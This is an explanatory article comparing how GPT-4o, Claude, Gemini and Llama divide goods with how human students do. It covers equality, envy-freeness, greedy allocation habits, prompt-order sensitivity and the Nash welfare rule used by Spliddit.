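| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 | 39.7 |
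| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 36.2 | 71.0 |

People and models differ most on equality. Nearly a third of people's answers were equitable, compared with less than a tenth of each model's. The few equitable divisions that models returned usually had another advantage. In instance 1, for example, (49, 48) has the smallest gap and is also envy-free. Llama returned 65 equitable divisions, and 64 of them were also envy-free.

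All four models maximized the total more often than people did, Llama about three times as often. Claude returned envy-free divisions significantly more often than people did, and GPT-4o about as often as people. GPT-4o also returned maximin divisions about as often as people, while the other three models did so less often. Gemini gave answers that met none of the criteria 27.9% of the time, compared with 14 to 15% for people and the other models.

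Comparisons between people and models within a column are safer than comparisons between columns. Hosseini and Khanna point out that instance 5 has 28 envy-free divisions but only one perfectly equal division, so people's higher score for envy-freeness doesn't mean that they care about it more.

They also rank the answers in a second way, assigning each answer to exactly one group according to the full combination of criteria it meets. The "EF" group therefore contains only answers that are envy-free and meet none of the other criteria. Of Claude's answers, 51.1% were envy-free, but only 12.9% are in this group. The other envy-free answers are in groups such as "EF+PO" (14.8%) and "EF+RMM" (7.7%).

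| Rank | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EQ* (12.4%) | PO (20.4%) | PO (14.9%) | EF (19.0%) | USW (30.8%) |
| 2 | EF (9.9%) | USW (11.2%) | EF+PO (14.8%) | PO (16.8%) | PO (26.0%) |
| 3 | EF+RMM+PO (9.0%) | EF+RMM+PO (9.9%) | EF (12.9%) | USW (11.6%) | EF+RMM (7.2%) |

Hosseini and Khanna conclude from this ranking that people prefer equality, while models neglect it and put efficiency first. The claim about equality is well supported, since answers that met only the criterion of perfect equality are the largest group among people and appear in no model's top five. The claim about efficiency is weaker. GPT-4o gave 204 answers that were Pareto optimal and met no other criterion, but 145 of them came from the three instances with money, where many ways of splitting the money are Pareto optimal. This category also includes some nearly equal divisions.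 In instance 10, the students' most common answer was (44, 45, 44), which is one unit away from perfect equality but still counts as only Pareto optimal.

### Handing out goods one at a time

Instance 6 shows where the equal divisions went missing. Its four goods have these values:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person 2 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

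The students' most common answer was the equal division, (45, 45, 45). GPT-4o returned it once in 100 answers, and the other three models never did. Picking at random from the 256 possible divisions would produce it about as rarely.

Hosseini and Khanna saw a possible reason in the models' explanations, which described greedy procedures. These procedures give the goods one by one to people who value them highly, without reconsidering earlier choices. There are two natural ways to do this, and one or the other produces each model's most common answer to instance 6.

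One way to divide the goods is to give each to whoever values it most. Person 1 gets A, person 2 gets B, and person 3 gets both C and D, for payoffs of (48, 20, 97). This division gives the largest possible total, but it leaves person 2 with very little. Llama gave this answer 69% of the time.

The other way is to give each person their favourite good. Person 1 gets A, person 2 gets C and person 3 gets D, for payoffs of (48, 40, 52), and nobody envies anybody. B is left over. Gemini's most common answer (29%) was to throw B away, which leaves the payoffs unchanged. Claude (57%) and GPT-4o (43%) most often gave it to person 2, who values it most, for payoffs of (48, 60, 52).

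Neither procedure can reach the equal division, (45, 45, 45). In that division, person 1 gets D, person 2 gets A and B, and person 3 gets C, so nobody receives their favourite good. Going through the goods fails at the first step because it gives A to person 1, who values it at 48, but the equal division gives A to person 2, who values it at 25. Finding the equal division requires comparing whole divisions with a target and accepting individual steps that look bad.

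Most of the Bonn students' explanations described much the same shortcut. But in instance 6, about a third of the students abandoned it to make the payoffs equal, which the models almost never did.

The same procedure can make a model look as if it shares people's values even if it doesn't consider fairness. In instance 5, giving each of the six goods to the person who values it most results in (52, 48, 51). This division is envy-free, best for the worst-off person and largest in total, and it was the most common answer among both people and models.

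Some answers also contain plain mistakes. In one reply to instance 2, GPT-4o allocated three of the four goods, for payoffs of 47, 48 and 20, and proposed giving the last one to the person with the lowest total. It then gave the good to person 1, who had 47, instead of person 3, who had 20. The result was (52, 48, 20), which meets none of the criteria. Giving the good to person 3 would have produced (47, 48, 43), which is envy-free and Pareto optimal. GPT-4o called its method "Max-Min Fair Allocation", although Hosseini and Khanna note that no such procedure exists.

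GPT-4o's stated aim was to help the worst-off person, but its division failed to do so because of a wrong comparison between two numbers. Anyone who looked only at the payoffs might conclude that GPT-4o treated leaving someone with 20 as acceptable. A written explanation isn't proof of how a model arrived at its answer, though.

### The worst-off person and larger gaps

Hosseini and Khanna describe maximin as a secondary consideration for the models. They report that the models favoured envy-freeness in instances 1 and 2, where no division is both envy-free and best for the worst-off person. In the other instances, the models preferred divisions that met both criteria to divisions that met only one.

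That description suits Claude and GPT-4o better than Llama and Gemini. In instance 2, Claude (77%) and GPT-4o (29%) most often returned the envy-free division (47, 48, 43). Llama (62%) and Gemini (36%) most often returned (47, 93, 20), which has the largest total but leaves person 3 with less than half of what the equal division would give them. Only 9% of students chose this division. In instance 6, Gemini's most common answer threw away a good that would have raised the lowest payoff from 40 to 48.

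Many of the unequal divisions in the Bonn instances have small gaps, so a model might ignore equality only because little is at stake. Hosseini and Khanna therefore changed the values in instances 2 and 4 to widen the gaps. The table breaks down each model's 100 answers to the new version of instance 2.

| Payoffs | Gap | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 50) | 0 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
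| (60, 50, 65) | 15 | 17 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| (60, 50, 45) | 15 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (60, 75, 35) | 40 | 32 | 86 | 14 | 15 |
| (60, 125, 20) | 105 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 66 |
| Other | | 28 | 0 | 60 | 16 |

The models still rarely chose the equal division. That alone could be a reasonable way to avoid waste, since (60, 50, 65) is at least as good for everyone as the equal division and better for two of them. Claude's answers are harder to justify, because 86 of 100 were (60, 75, 35), which has a larger gap between the highest and lowest values, a lower minimum and a smaller total than (60, 50, 65). Hosseini and Khanna classify (60, 75, 35) as envy-free, but person 3 values person 2's good at 45 and their own bundle at only 35.

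Claude may have chosen this division by following its usual procedure. The division gives each person the same goods as (47, 48, 43), Claude's most common answer to the original instance. Persons 1 and 2 get their favourite goods, and person 3 gets the rest. Those remaining goods were worth 43 to person 3 in the original instance but are worth only 35 with the new values.

The new version of instance 4 supports the same conclusion. The equal division, (40, 40, 40), is a poor test because everyone would gain at least 15 by moving to (65, 55, 55). The models' allocation of the fourth good, which is worth 10 to each person, is more informative. If each person receives their favourite good, the payoffs before the fourth is allocated are (65, 55, 45). Giving it to person 3 halves the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, raises the lowest and makes nobody envious. GPT-4o did this in 53 answers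 and Claude in 29, but Gemini and Llama only once each.

Gemini threw the good away in 80 of its 100 answers. Most students had done the same in the original instance, where discarding the good kept the payoffs within one unit of each other. With the new values, giving the good to person 3 would achieve anything that throwing it away does, and do it better. No level of tolerance for inequality explains Gemini's choice, but a habit of discarding a low-value good with no obvious recipient would.

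### Money that could close the gap

Money should make equality easier to reach, but the models seldom used it for this purpose. More than half of the students chose the equal division in instance 7, but GPT-4o returned it in 8% of answers, Gemini in 2%, and Claude and Llama in none. Gemini returned the envy-free alternative in 4% of answers, and the other models never did.

Between 59% and 79% of the answers from GPT-4o, Claude and Llama were Pareto optimal but met no other criterion. We would expect this from a model that assigned the goods sensibly and then split the money without a clear aim. If each person gets the good that most students gave them, there are 21 ways to split the five units of money in whole numbers. All 21 are Pareto optimal, but only one is equal and only one is envy-free. Choosing among them at random would produce equality about 5% of the time, not far below GPT-4o's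 8%.

Envy is much easier to avoid in instance 8. If the goods are divided in the students' most common way, worth (48, 60, 52), the same method of counting shows that 29 of the 36 ways to split the seven units leave nobody envious. The share of envy-free answers was 77% for GPT-4o, 66% for Claude, 53% for Gemini and 40% for Llama. Hosseini and Khanna suggest that the number of suitable splits may explain this success. The models are unlikely to have weighed envy heavily in instance 8 but not in instance 7, so their scores must depend heavily on how hard envy-free divisions are to find.

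Instance 10 shows the same pattern for equality. Nearly a fifth of students (18.7%) left everyone with exactly 44 by giving player 2 eight of the nine units and throwing the last one away. None of the models' 400 answers was perfectly equal.

Hosseini and Khanna then built four simpler instances to see how the models use money. In each, two people share two goods and 50 units of money. Person 2 always values the goods at 60 and 40. Person 1 values them at 90 and 10 in the first instance, 80 and 20 in the second, 70 and 30 in the third, and 60 and 40 in the fourth.

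Every one of these instances has exactly one division that is perfectly equal, envy-free and largest in total. Person 1 gets the first good, which they value at a, and person 2 gets the second, which they value at 40. Equality requires a + p₁ = 40 + p₂, and using all the money requires p₁ + p₂ = 50, so

p₁ = (90 − a)/2

Person 1 should therefore get 0, 5, 10 and 15 units in the four instances, and person 2 should get the rest. In the second instance, for example, both end up with 85.

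GPT-4o returned this division in a large fraction of its answers, but the other models rarely did. GPT-4o, Claude and Llama most often returned a division with the largest total. This is easy to achieve, because any split of the full 50 units maximizes the total once each good goes to the person who values it most. Gemini avoided envy more often than it maximized the total, mainly by discarding some of the money.

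The fourth instance produced the clearest failure. Both people value the goods at 60 and 40, and every model except GPT-4o split the money equally. That split looks fair only if the money is considered alone, because it adds 25 to each side of an unequal division of goods. One person ends up with 85 and the other with 65, so the second would prefer the first's share. Giving 15 to the first person and 35 to the second would have left each with 75.

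### A preference or a failed search

The models' unequal divisions may reflect a low regard for equality or a failure to find an equal division, and Hosseini and Khanna suggest both explanations. They describe the models as putting efficiency ahead of fairness, but also attribute the mismatch with people to greedy procedures, logical errors and misused definitions.

The evidence suggests that GPT-4o and Claude often missed the equal division because they failed to find it. GPT-4o often found it with two people and two goods but seldom with three people and three goods. Even when Hosseini and Khanna told the models to find the division of instance 7 that gives everyone equal value, GPT-4o succeeded in only 37% of answers and no other model in more than 7%. When the equal division appeared in a list of options, GPT-4o and Claude usually chose it.

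Gemini and Llama also rarely chose equality from the list. They made the same kinds of mistakes as the other two models, but a better search alone would probably not have made their answers resemble people's.

Preference and search can't be fully separated, because how long someone searches depends partly on how much they care about the result. Students who gave everyone 45 in instance 6 must have rejected easier divisions. A respondent who stops at the first acceptable division may have only a weak preference for equality, or may not suspect that an equal division exists. The distinction still matters in practice. If a model favours equality but can't find an equal division, an ordinary program can calculate the candidate divisions and let the model choose among them, but this wouldn't help with a model that prefers the largest total.

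Other work on dividing goods also gives mixed results. In *Don't Try This at Home*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah tested the same or closely related versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on other instances. Performance fell quickly as the number of people and goods grew, which is a sign of limited search. But *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, by the same three researchers, found that several models, when told to be fair, tended to improve collective welfare instead of distributing benefits equally.

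### Newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all since replaced the four models. Hosseini and Khanna compared GPT-4o with other versions of GPT, but none of these were newer. GPT-4-Turbo chose the largest total significantly more often than GPT-4o, while GPT-4-Preview and GPT-3.5-Turbo returned fewer divisions that were either fair or efficient. GPT-4o's answers were closest to people's. Answers therefore varied considerably between versions from a single company, so it is risky to extend the 2024 results to current models.

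Later reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, so they can try a division, check it and start again, which the greedy procedures do not do. No published study seems to have repeated the ten Bonn instances with such models, and the nearest evidence comes from other tasks.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) examines models that repeatedly choose who should receive something, and scores the results for fairness and efficiency. When the experimenters limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. If the same holds for dividing goods, models that reason for longer should produce more equal divisions. But the experiment varied how much the model wrote before choosing a recipient, and the effect may not carry over to a search through hundreds of complete divisions.

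The results of Han and colleagues suggest a different outcome. They asked newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, to judge their own share of a division. When these models could see everyone's bundle, they generally accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did and were stricter about other divisions. The models may apply a different standard when they divide goods among other people. If they apply the same one, better search would make them more reliable without making them more like the Bonn students. In instance 7, for example, they would choose the envy-free division over the equal one that most students preferred.

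## Choosing from a list, personas and other changes to the question

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly ever constructed a perfectly equal division, but they usually chose one when it appeared in a list. Hosseini and Khanna gave the four models a list of four or five divisions for Ann and Ben's instance and for each of instances 2, 5, 6 and 7 from Bonn. The options for the Bonn instances came mainly from the students' most common answers. They told the model who would get each good under each option, left it to work out the payoffs, and asked it to pick the fairest option and explain why.

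GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal division in more than 60% of its answers to every instance. Claude did so in more than 70%, except on instance 7, which includes money. Gemini chose it in less than 2% of answers and Llama in less than 1%. Gemini's most common choice in every instance was the division with the largest total. In instance 5 that division, (52, 48, 51), is also envy-free and best for the worst-off person. But in instance 7 the payoffs are (5, 40, 95), which raises the total from 135 to 140 by leaving person 1 with only the money.

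Choosing from a list moved GPT-4o and Claude towards equality, but they often favoured it more than the students did. Among students who had constructed one of the listed divisions, 32% made the equal one in instance 2, 12% in instance 5 and 37% in instance 6. GPT-4o and Claude both chose it more than 80% of the time in instances 5 and 6. The comparison is imperfect because the students never saw a list, which might have changed their answers too.

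### A gap of one unit

The options for instance 5 make the models' choice look rather strange.

| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Person 3 gets | Payoffs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | A, F | D, E | (52, 48, 51) | 4 |
| B, E | C, F | A, D | (45, 45, 45) | 0 |
| C, F | A, D | B, E | (47, 46, 47) | 1 |
| C | A | E | (32, 26, 30) | 6 |

The divisions worth (45, 45, 45) and (47, 46, 47) to the three people use the same bundles and differ only in who gets which. At (45, 45, 45), each person would rather have somebody else's bundle. If they all traded to reach (47, 46, 47), everyone would gain, nobody would envy anybody, and the highest and lowest values would differ by only one unit. GPT-4o and Claude still chose (45, 45, 45) in more than 80% of their answers.

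Ordinary inequality aversion doesn't explain this choice well. Someone who weighs the gap against people's payoffs would have to care more about one unit of inequality than about the five units the three people lose in total. The choice makes more sense if the model interprets "fairest" as "exactly equal", or if seeing three identical numbers makes it more likely to pick that option.

### A hidden preference or a conspicuous option

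Khanna (2026), in *Ethical Decision-making with AI*, calls the reversal a "value–action gap", meaning that the models favour equality but have difficulty computing it. This description fits only two of the four models, but it is plausible for those two, because constructing an answer to instance 6 means searching 256 divisions, whereas choosing from the list takes a few additions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a more general pattern in which language models are better at checking answers than at producing them.

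The rival explanation is that the list draws attention to equality. Once a model has added up the payoffs, (45, 45, 45) stands out beside (48, 60, 52), and "everyone gets the same" is an easy reason to give. If so, GPT-4o and Claude favour equality only when someone shows them an equal division, rather than starting with a preference for it and failing to act on it.

Hosseini and Khanna also made lists with no perfectly equal option, to see whether the models would still avoid large gaps. The table gives the percentage of answers for each option.

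| Instance | Payoffs | Gap | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (45, 45, 25) | 20 | 89 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | (48, 45, 25) | 23 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (47, 48, 20) | 28 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | (52, 48, 20) | 32 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 2 | (92, 45, 20) | 72 | 0 | 14 | 93 | 73 |
| 7 | (35, 35, 45) | 10 | 53 | 43 | 0 | 14 |
| 7 | (30, 40, 45) | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | (30, 40, 50) | 20 | 46 | 23 | 64 | 31 |
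| 7 | (25, 45, 50) | 25 | 0 | 29 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | (25, 40, 55) | 30 | 0 | 5 | 28 | 46 |

In instance 2, GPT-4o and Claude usually preferred (45, 45, 25) to (48, 45, 25), although the second option gives person 1 three more units and leaves the other two people with the same amounts. The lowest payoff is 25 in both, so concern for the worst-off person can't explain the choice, but a preference for smaller gaps between people's payoffs can.

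The evidence from instance 7 is weaker. Claude chose the allocation with the smallest gap in fewer than half of its answers, and GPT-4o was almost evenly split between (35, 35, 45) and (30, 40, 50). The second of these gives persons 2 and 3 their favourite goods and compensates person 1 with all the money, much as the greedy procedures would.

These lists don't rule out the rival explanation. In both, the option with the smallest gap is also the only one that gives two people the same payoff, so a model that favours matching numbers would make the same choice as one that favours less inequality.

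Two changes to the experiment would help separate the explanations. The first is to replace (45, 45, 45) with something like (46, 45, 44) and shuffle the options. A model that prefers small gaps should still choose it, while one that prefers identical numbers should choose it less often. The second is to remove the list and give the model a program that finds the best division by any standard the model names. If GPT-4o prefers equality but can't find an equal division itself, it should use the program to find one without being prompted to. If it uses the program to find the largest total instead, the preference in the list experiment probably came from the list.

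Research on newer models gives some reason to take the rival explanation seriously. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models requests for tasks such as allocating objects and scheduling meetings. The model had to decide whether to act, ask a question or propose relaxing a constraint. The requests came in pairs, and acting was justified in only one of each pair. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (2026) decided both correctly in 76.67% of pairs under the original instructions, and in 98.33% of the same pairs when the instructions specified exactly what the answer should contain. The score counts only the decisions, so the more exact instructions changed what the model decided as well as how it presented the answer.

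Models can still make mistakes when they choose from a list. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and other models chose among solutions to larger problems with ranked preferences. They often selected an option that violated the criterion they seemed to be aiming for in their reasoning. Adding up three people's payoffs is easier than solving these problems, but choosing from a list still depends partly on calculation.

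It may be a mistake to treat either kind of answer as the model's real preference. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short answers and in long ones. In practice, the constructed answers are more relevant for someone who wants a model to draft a division, and the choices from lists for someone who wants it to compare finished proposals.

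### Popularity and labels

Hosseini and Khanna then added the percentage of students who had given each listed answer. This changed the most common choice of Claude, Gemini and Llama in instances 2 and 6. GPT-4o chose equality significantly less often in instance 5, where the prompt now showed how few students had chosen it. The models evidently use information about popular opinion. This could make their answers more like people's, but it doesn't mean that they would reach the same judgement without that information.

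In another version, each option came with its payoffs and a short explanation of the criteria it met. Llama, which had almost never chosen equality, now chose it most often in four of the five instances. GPT-4o had chosen equality most often in every instance, but in two it switched to the division that is best for the worst-off person. Claude and Gemini switched to such a division in three instances.

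Hosseini and Khanna suspect that the models responded to keywords such as "maximin" and "equitable". The explanations may also have given GPT-4o a better basis for its choice, because they make it easier to notice that another listed division gives everybody more in each of the three instances where the equal division isn't best for the worst-off person. The payoffs and the labels appeared together, so the results can't separate the effect of clearer arithmetic from that of approving words.

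### Asking for a criterion outright

If the models only lack a clear aim, stating one should help. Hosseini and Khanna tested this with an objective version, which told the model to find a division that met a given criterion, such as everyone valuing their own bundle equally, and a persona version, which told the model that it cared about the criterion. The table shows the average percentage of answers that met the criterion, with the objective version first. Each average covers four instances: Ann and Ben's, instance 2, instance 7, and a fourth, which is instance 5 for equality and instance 3 for the other criteria.

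| Requested criterion | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQ* | 17.3 / 17.5 | 5.0 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 3.5 | 2.0 / 0.5 |
| EF | 34.3 / 26.3 | 28.3 / 25.3 | 14.5 / 19.8 | 6.0 / 6.3 |
| RMM | 48.3 / 37.3 | 61.8 / 30.8 | 27.0 / 15.8 | 12.3 / 4.8 |
| USW | 47.8 / 67.3 | 94.8 / 99.8 | 70.8 / 64.8 | 63.0 / 68.0 |

Equality was the hardest criterion for every model to meet. Even in Ann and Ben's problem, which has only 27 possible divisions, GPT-4o gave an equal division in just 16% of answers when told to, and Claude in 12%. In instance 5, which has 4,096 possible divisions, no model exceeded 3%. The division with the largest total is much easier to find, because a model can decide who gets each good separately.

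These failures support Khanna's view that the models have trouble computing equality. They also make a persona a poor test of values here, because a model that fully adopted the persona might still give the wrong division.

However, how hard a division is to find can depend on how the request is worded. In instance 7, the equal division is also the maximin one, so both requests have the same correct answer. Claude found it in 2% of answers when asked for equality and in 77% when asked to help the worst-off person. The maximin request may make the answer easier to find because it suggests giving the money to whoever has least.

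When the maximin request was phrased as a persona, Claude chose the same division in only 8% of answers. Hosseini and Khanna see little qualitative difference between stating an objective and assigning a persona, which is roughly true for equality but not for Claude's maximin answers.

They also tried requests that didn't mention fairness. When they asked for a division that was "acceptable by all" or the "most desirable", or just for "an allocation", all four models shifted towards the division with the largest total. For the last two wordings, that division was every model's most common answer in Ann and Ben's instance and in instances 2 and 3. GPT-4o and Claude may therefore choose equality from a list because they associate it with the word "fairest", and not because they would recommend it whatever the wording, but nobody tested this by repeating the list experiment without that word.

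### A worked example

Hosseini and Khanna also showed the models a worked example before asking them to construct their own answer to a new instance. The example described four ways of dividing Ann and Ben's goods and explained which criteria each one met. For instance 7, they used a version of the example with money.

In instance 2, Claude returned the equal division in 44% of answers and GPT-4o in 28%, both significant increases. In instance 7, GPT-4o's share rose from 8% to 22%, while Claude still never returned it. In instance 6, the example made almost no difference, and GPT-4o returned the equal division in 3% of answers and Claude in none. Gemini and Llama returned it in at most 2% of answers in any of the three instances.

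The contrast between instances 2 and 6 is hard to explain by search difficulty alone. Both have 256 possible divisions, and in both the equal division gives nobody their favourite good. But in instance 2 the equal division is also best for the worst-off person, while in instance 6 another division would give everyone more. If Claude missed the equal division only because it was hard to find, the example should have helped in both instances.

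The example may have discouraged wasteful equality, though, because it explains that another division would leave the worst-off person with more than Ann and Ben's equal division does. A model that applied the same reasoning to instance 6 would reject (45, 45, 45) even if it found that division.

### Making the model a recipient

The models' answers changed between instance 6 and instance 9, its counterpart in which the respondent is also a recipient, whereas the students' answers had not changed significantly. Hosseini and Khanna also tested the models in a second role in instance 9 and in two roles in instance 2. In the table, the number before each arrow is a person's payoff in the model's most common answer as a spectator, and the number after it is that person's payoff when the model takes their place. Roles in instance 9 are numbered as in instance 6.

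| | Instance 2, person 2 | Instance 2, person 3 | Instances 6 and 9, person 2 | Instances 6 and 9, person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 → 48 | 43 → 52 | 60 → 20 | 52 → 54 |
| Claude | 48 → 48 | 43 → 23 | 60 → 40 | 52 → 54 |
| Gemini | 93 → 48 | 20 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 52 → 97 |
| Llama | 93 → 93 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 97 → 97 |

The changes from 52 to 54 reflect only the slightly different values in instance 9. GPT-4o favoured itself as person 3 in instance 2 but took far less as person 2 in instance 9. Gemini nearly doubled its payoff in one role and accepted about half as much in another. Claude was the most self-denying. In 88% of its answers as person 2 in instance 9, it threw away a good worth 20 to itself and at most 4 to anyone else.

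These answers don't clearly show selfishness or generosity, because the role wasn't the only change. The prompt for instance 9 repeated the Bonn questionnaire's request for a proposal that everyone would accept. The request for a division "acceptable by all" had already pushed models towards the largest total when they were spectators. GPT-4o's most common answer as person 2 is the division with the largest total, which gives it 20 and another person 97. Instance 9 also lists the people and goods in a different order from instance 6, which can have a large effect by itself.

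### The order of the list and the format of the answer

The models' answers changed when the people or goods were listed in a different order, even though the division problem was the same. As a spectator in instance 2, Claude returned (47, 48, 43) in 77% of answers. When Hosseini and Khanna listed the people in another order, Claude gave the equivalent division in only 4%. When they shuffled both the people and the goods, the figure was just one point below the original 77%. Llama's most common answer to instance 6 fell from 69% of answers to 5% when both orders changed. GPT-4o was steadier. Its most common answer stayed the same throughout, but the share of that answer still changed by as much as 23 points.

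Requiring a fixed answer format from the start also affected GPT-4o and Claude, and it changed the most common answer in five of the ten Bonn instances for Llama and six for Gemini. Hosseini and Khanna suggest that a format organized by goods encourages the model to find the best recipient for each good in turn, and several models did give more goods to whoever valued them most.

Answers also varied less in the fixed format, which could be mistaken for a firmer preference. In instance 5, Gemini returned (52, 48, 51) 99 times out of 100. When Hosseini and Khanna shuffled the goods, it returned that answer only 7 times.

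Han and colleagues found that newer reasoning models were similarly sensitive to wording. The models' written reasoning depended more on the question than on the properties of the division.

A percentage from these experiments therefore describes a model's response to one version of a question. With 100 runs, the margin of error for a figure like Claude's 77% is about 8 points either way, but a new order of names changed that figure by 73 points. More runs of the same prompt would narrow the margin without showing the effect of order. The finding that models rarely achieve equality when they construct a division themselves is more secure, because it appeared in all four models and persisted even when Hosseini and Khanna asked for equality directly. Varying the order between runs would give better individual figures. Instance 2 has 144 possible orders of people and goods, so trying each once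 would take only 44 more runs than repeating a single order 100 times.

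## Random instances and real disputes from Spliddit

The ten Bonn instances are small and carefully built, so a model's answers to them may not carry over to other problems. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on tens of thousands of randomly generated instances and several thousand from the website Spliddit. They concluded that models asked to be fair prioritize high total value over avoiding envy. Hosseini and Khanna, however, often got envy-free answers from the same models on small hand-made instances. The way Cookson and colleagues generated their values may explain part of the difference.

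### Scoring a division

Every good had to go to someone. Cookson and colleagues scored each division by how close it came to meeting a criterion, because a division that narrowly misses a criterion is very different from one that leaves somebody with nothing.

The EF1 score is the largest number α between 0 and 1 such that, for every pair of people i and j where j has any goods, some good g in Aⱼ satisfies

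vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ α · vᵢ(Aⱼ without g)

Suppose Ann gets the piano and the desk, and Ben gets the painting, which he values at 25. Ben ignores the desk, the good he values most in Ann's bundle, and compares his painting with her piano, which he values at 35. The score is 25/35, or 71%. The score for the whole division is the lowest score of any pair. If one person out of ten gets nothing while someone else has two goods that this person values, the score is 0, even if the other nine do well.

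The welfare score is the total utility divided by the largest possible total. Ann and Ben's payoffs here are (65, 25), so the score is 90/120, or 75%. The table adds two other divisions and shows the effect of doubling all of Ben's values, to 70, 80 and 50.

| Ann gets | Ben gets | EF1 score | Welfare score | Welfare score with Ben's values doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano, painting | Desk | 100% | 100% | 80% |
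| Piano, desk | Painting | 71% | 75% | 57.5% |
| Nothing | Everything | 0% | 83% | 100% |

Doubling Ben's values doesn't affect the EF1 scores. But Ben now values every object more than Ann does, so the total is largest when he gets everything.

### The Nash rule

Cookson and colleagues compared the models against maximum Nash welfare, a rule that selects the division with the largest product of utilities, ∏ᵢ vᵢ(Aᵢ). For Ann and Ben, that is the first division in the table, with a product of 80 × 40 = 3,200. The division with the second-largest product gives Ann only the piano, for 45 × 65 = 2,925. Any division that leaves one sibling with nothing has a product of 0.

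Doubling Ben's values doubles every product, so the rule still chooses the same division. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, call such a rule scale-free. They also prove that the rule always produces an EF1 division when values are additive.

The main step of the proof shows that if Ann's envy of Ben survived the removal of any single good, moving one good to her would raise the product. Let a and b be their payoffs, both above zero, and let B be what Ben's bundle is worth to Ann. Moving a good worth x to her and y to him raises the product if (a + x)(b − y) > ab, which is the same as

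(y/x)(a + x) < b

We pick the good with the lowest ratio y/x among those in Ben's bundle that Ann values. That ratio can't be higher than b/B, the ratio for the whole bundle. Ann would still envy Ben if this good were removed from his bundle, so a + x < B. Multiplying these two inequalities gives the inequality above, so the original division can't have had the largest product. A division with the largest product must also be Pareto optimal, since a change that helped somebody and hurt nobody would raise the product.

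Spliddit has used the Nash rule since May 2016. The site asks each person to spread 1,000 points over the goods, and XRDS's *Spliddit*, a magazine article about it, suggests using it for heirs, divorcing couples and roommates. Caragiannis and colleagues quote an email from one of four brothers dividing more than 30 pieces of inherited furniture. He had tried the site's demo with three people who each put 200 points on each of five goods, and asked why one person got three goods and the others one each. The site's previous method looked for a maximin share division when it could find neither an envy-free nor a proportional one, and each person's maximin share was 200, the value of a single good. The Nash rule gives two people two goods each and the third person one, because 400 × 400 × 200 is larger than 600 × 200 × 200.

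### Where the instances came from

To generate each random instance, Cookson and colleagues first drew a "market value" for each good, as a share of the whole. They then drew a total number of points for each person, from (50 − λ)m to (50 + λ)m, where m is the number of goods. Finally, they assigned each point to a good at random, with probability equal to the good's market value. People therefore broadly agree about which goods are worth most, but their valuations vary by chance and their totals differ.

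The parameter λ controls how far the totals can differ. In the default setting, with five people, 15 goods and λ = 20, each person's total lies between 450 and 1,050. At λ = 0 every total is 750, and at λ = 40 the range is 150 to 1,350.

Suppose a good makes up a tenth of the market value. Somebody with a total of 450 will value it at about 45, and somebody with 1,050 at about 105. The second person will probably value nearly every other good more too, so giving that person almost everything maximizes total utility, as with Ben after his values doubled. Cookson and colleagues chose this method because it sharpens the conflict between fairness and welfare. They used two to ten people and up to five goods per person, with 200 instances for each setting.

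The Spliddit data contain 5,295 instances, and the study used the 4,835 in which everyone can get something they value. About two-thirds involve three people and just over a quarter involve two. Around 63% have exactly six goods, a surprisingly large share, so some may not be real disputes and could come from visitors trying out the site.

### A high total and little protection from envy

The table gives the average scores of the three models and the Nash rule. The scores measure how close the divisions came to meeting each criterion, so 35% for EF1 doesn't mean that 35% of the divisions satisfied EF1.

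| | EF1 | EF | PROP | MMS | Welfare | PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 13% | 20% | 33% | 92% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 15% | 22% | 35% | 94% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 8% | 12% | 18% | 94% | 99% |
| Nash rule | 100% | 67% | 81% | 99% | 86% | 100% |

The models achieved slightly more welfare than the Nash rule but scored far lower on all the measures that protect individuals. As λ increased, the Nash rule's EF1 score stayed perfect while its welfare fell. The models' welfare stayed high, but their EF1 scores fell rapidly. Adding people had a similar effect.

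The contrast between the welfare and EF1 scores looks starker than it is, because even a random division scores fairly high on welfare, whereas the EF1 score can easily be 0. In the default setting, a random division has an expected total value of about 750. The largest possible total is at least the value of giving everything to the person with the most points, which averages 950. A random division would therefore score somewhat under 80% for welfare. The models' welfare scores were well above that and above the Nash rule's, so they did tend to give goods to people who valued them highly.

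When there were as many goods as people, they were more likely to give everyone the same number of goods, even when this lowered the total. With five people, EF1 scores were much higher for five goods than for ten, and changed little beyond ten. Giving each person one good is an obvious pattern, and it always satisfies EF1 because removing the only good in a bundle leaves nothing to envy.

### Heirlooms, lists and definitions

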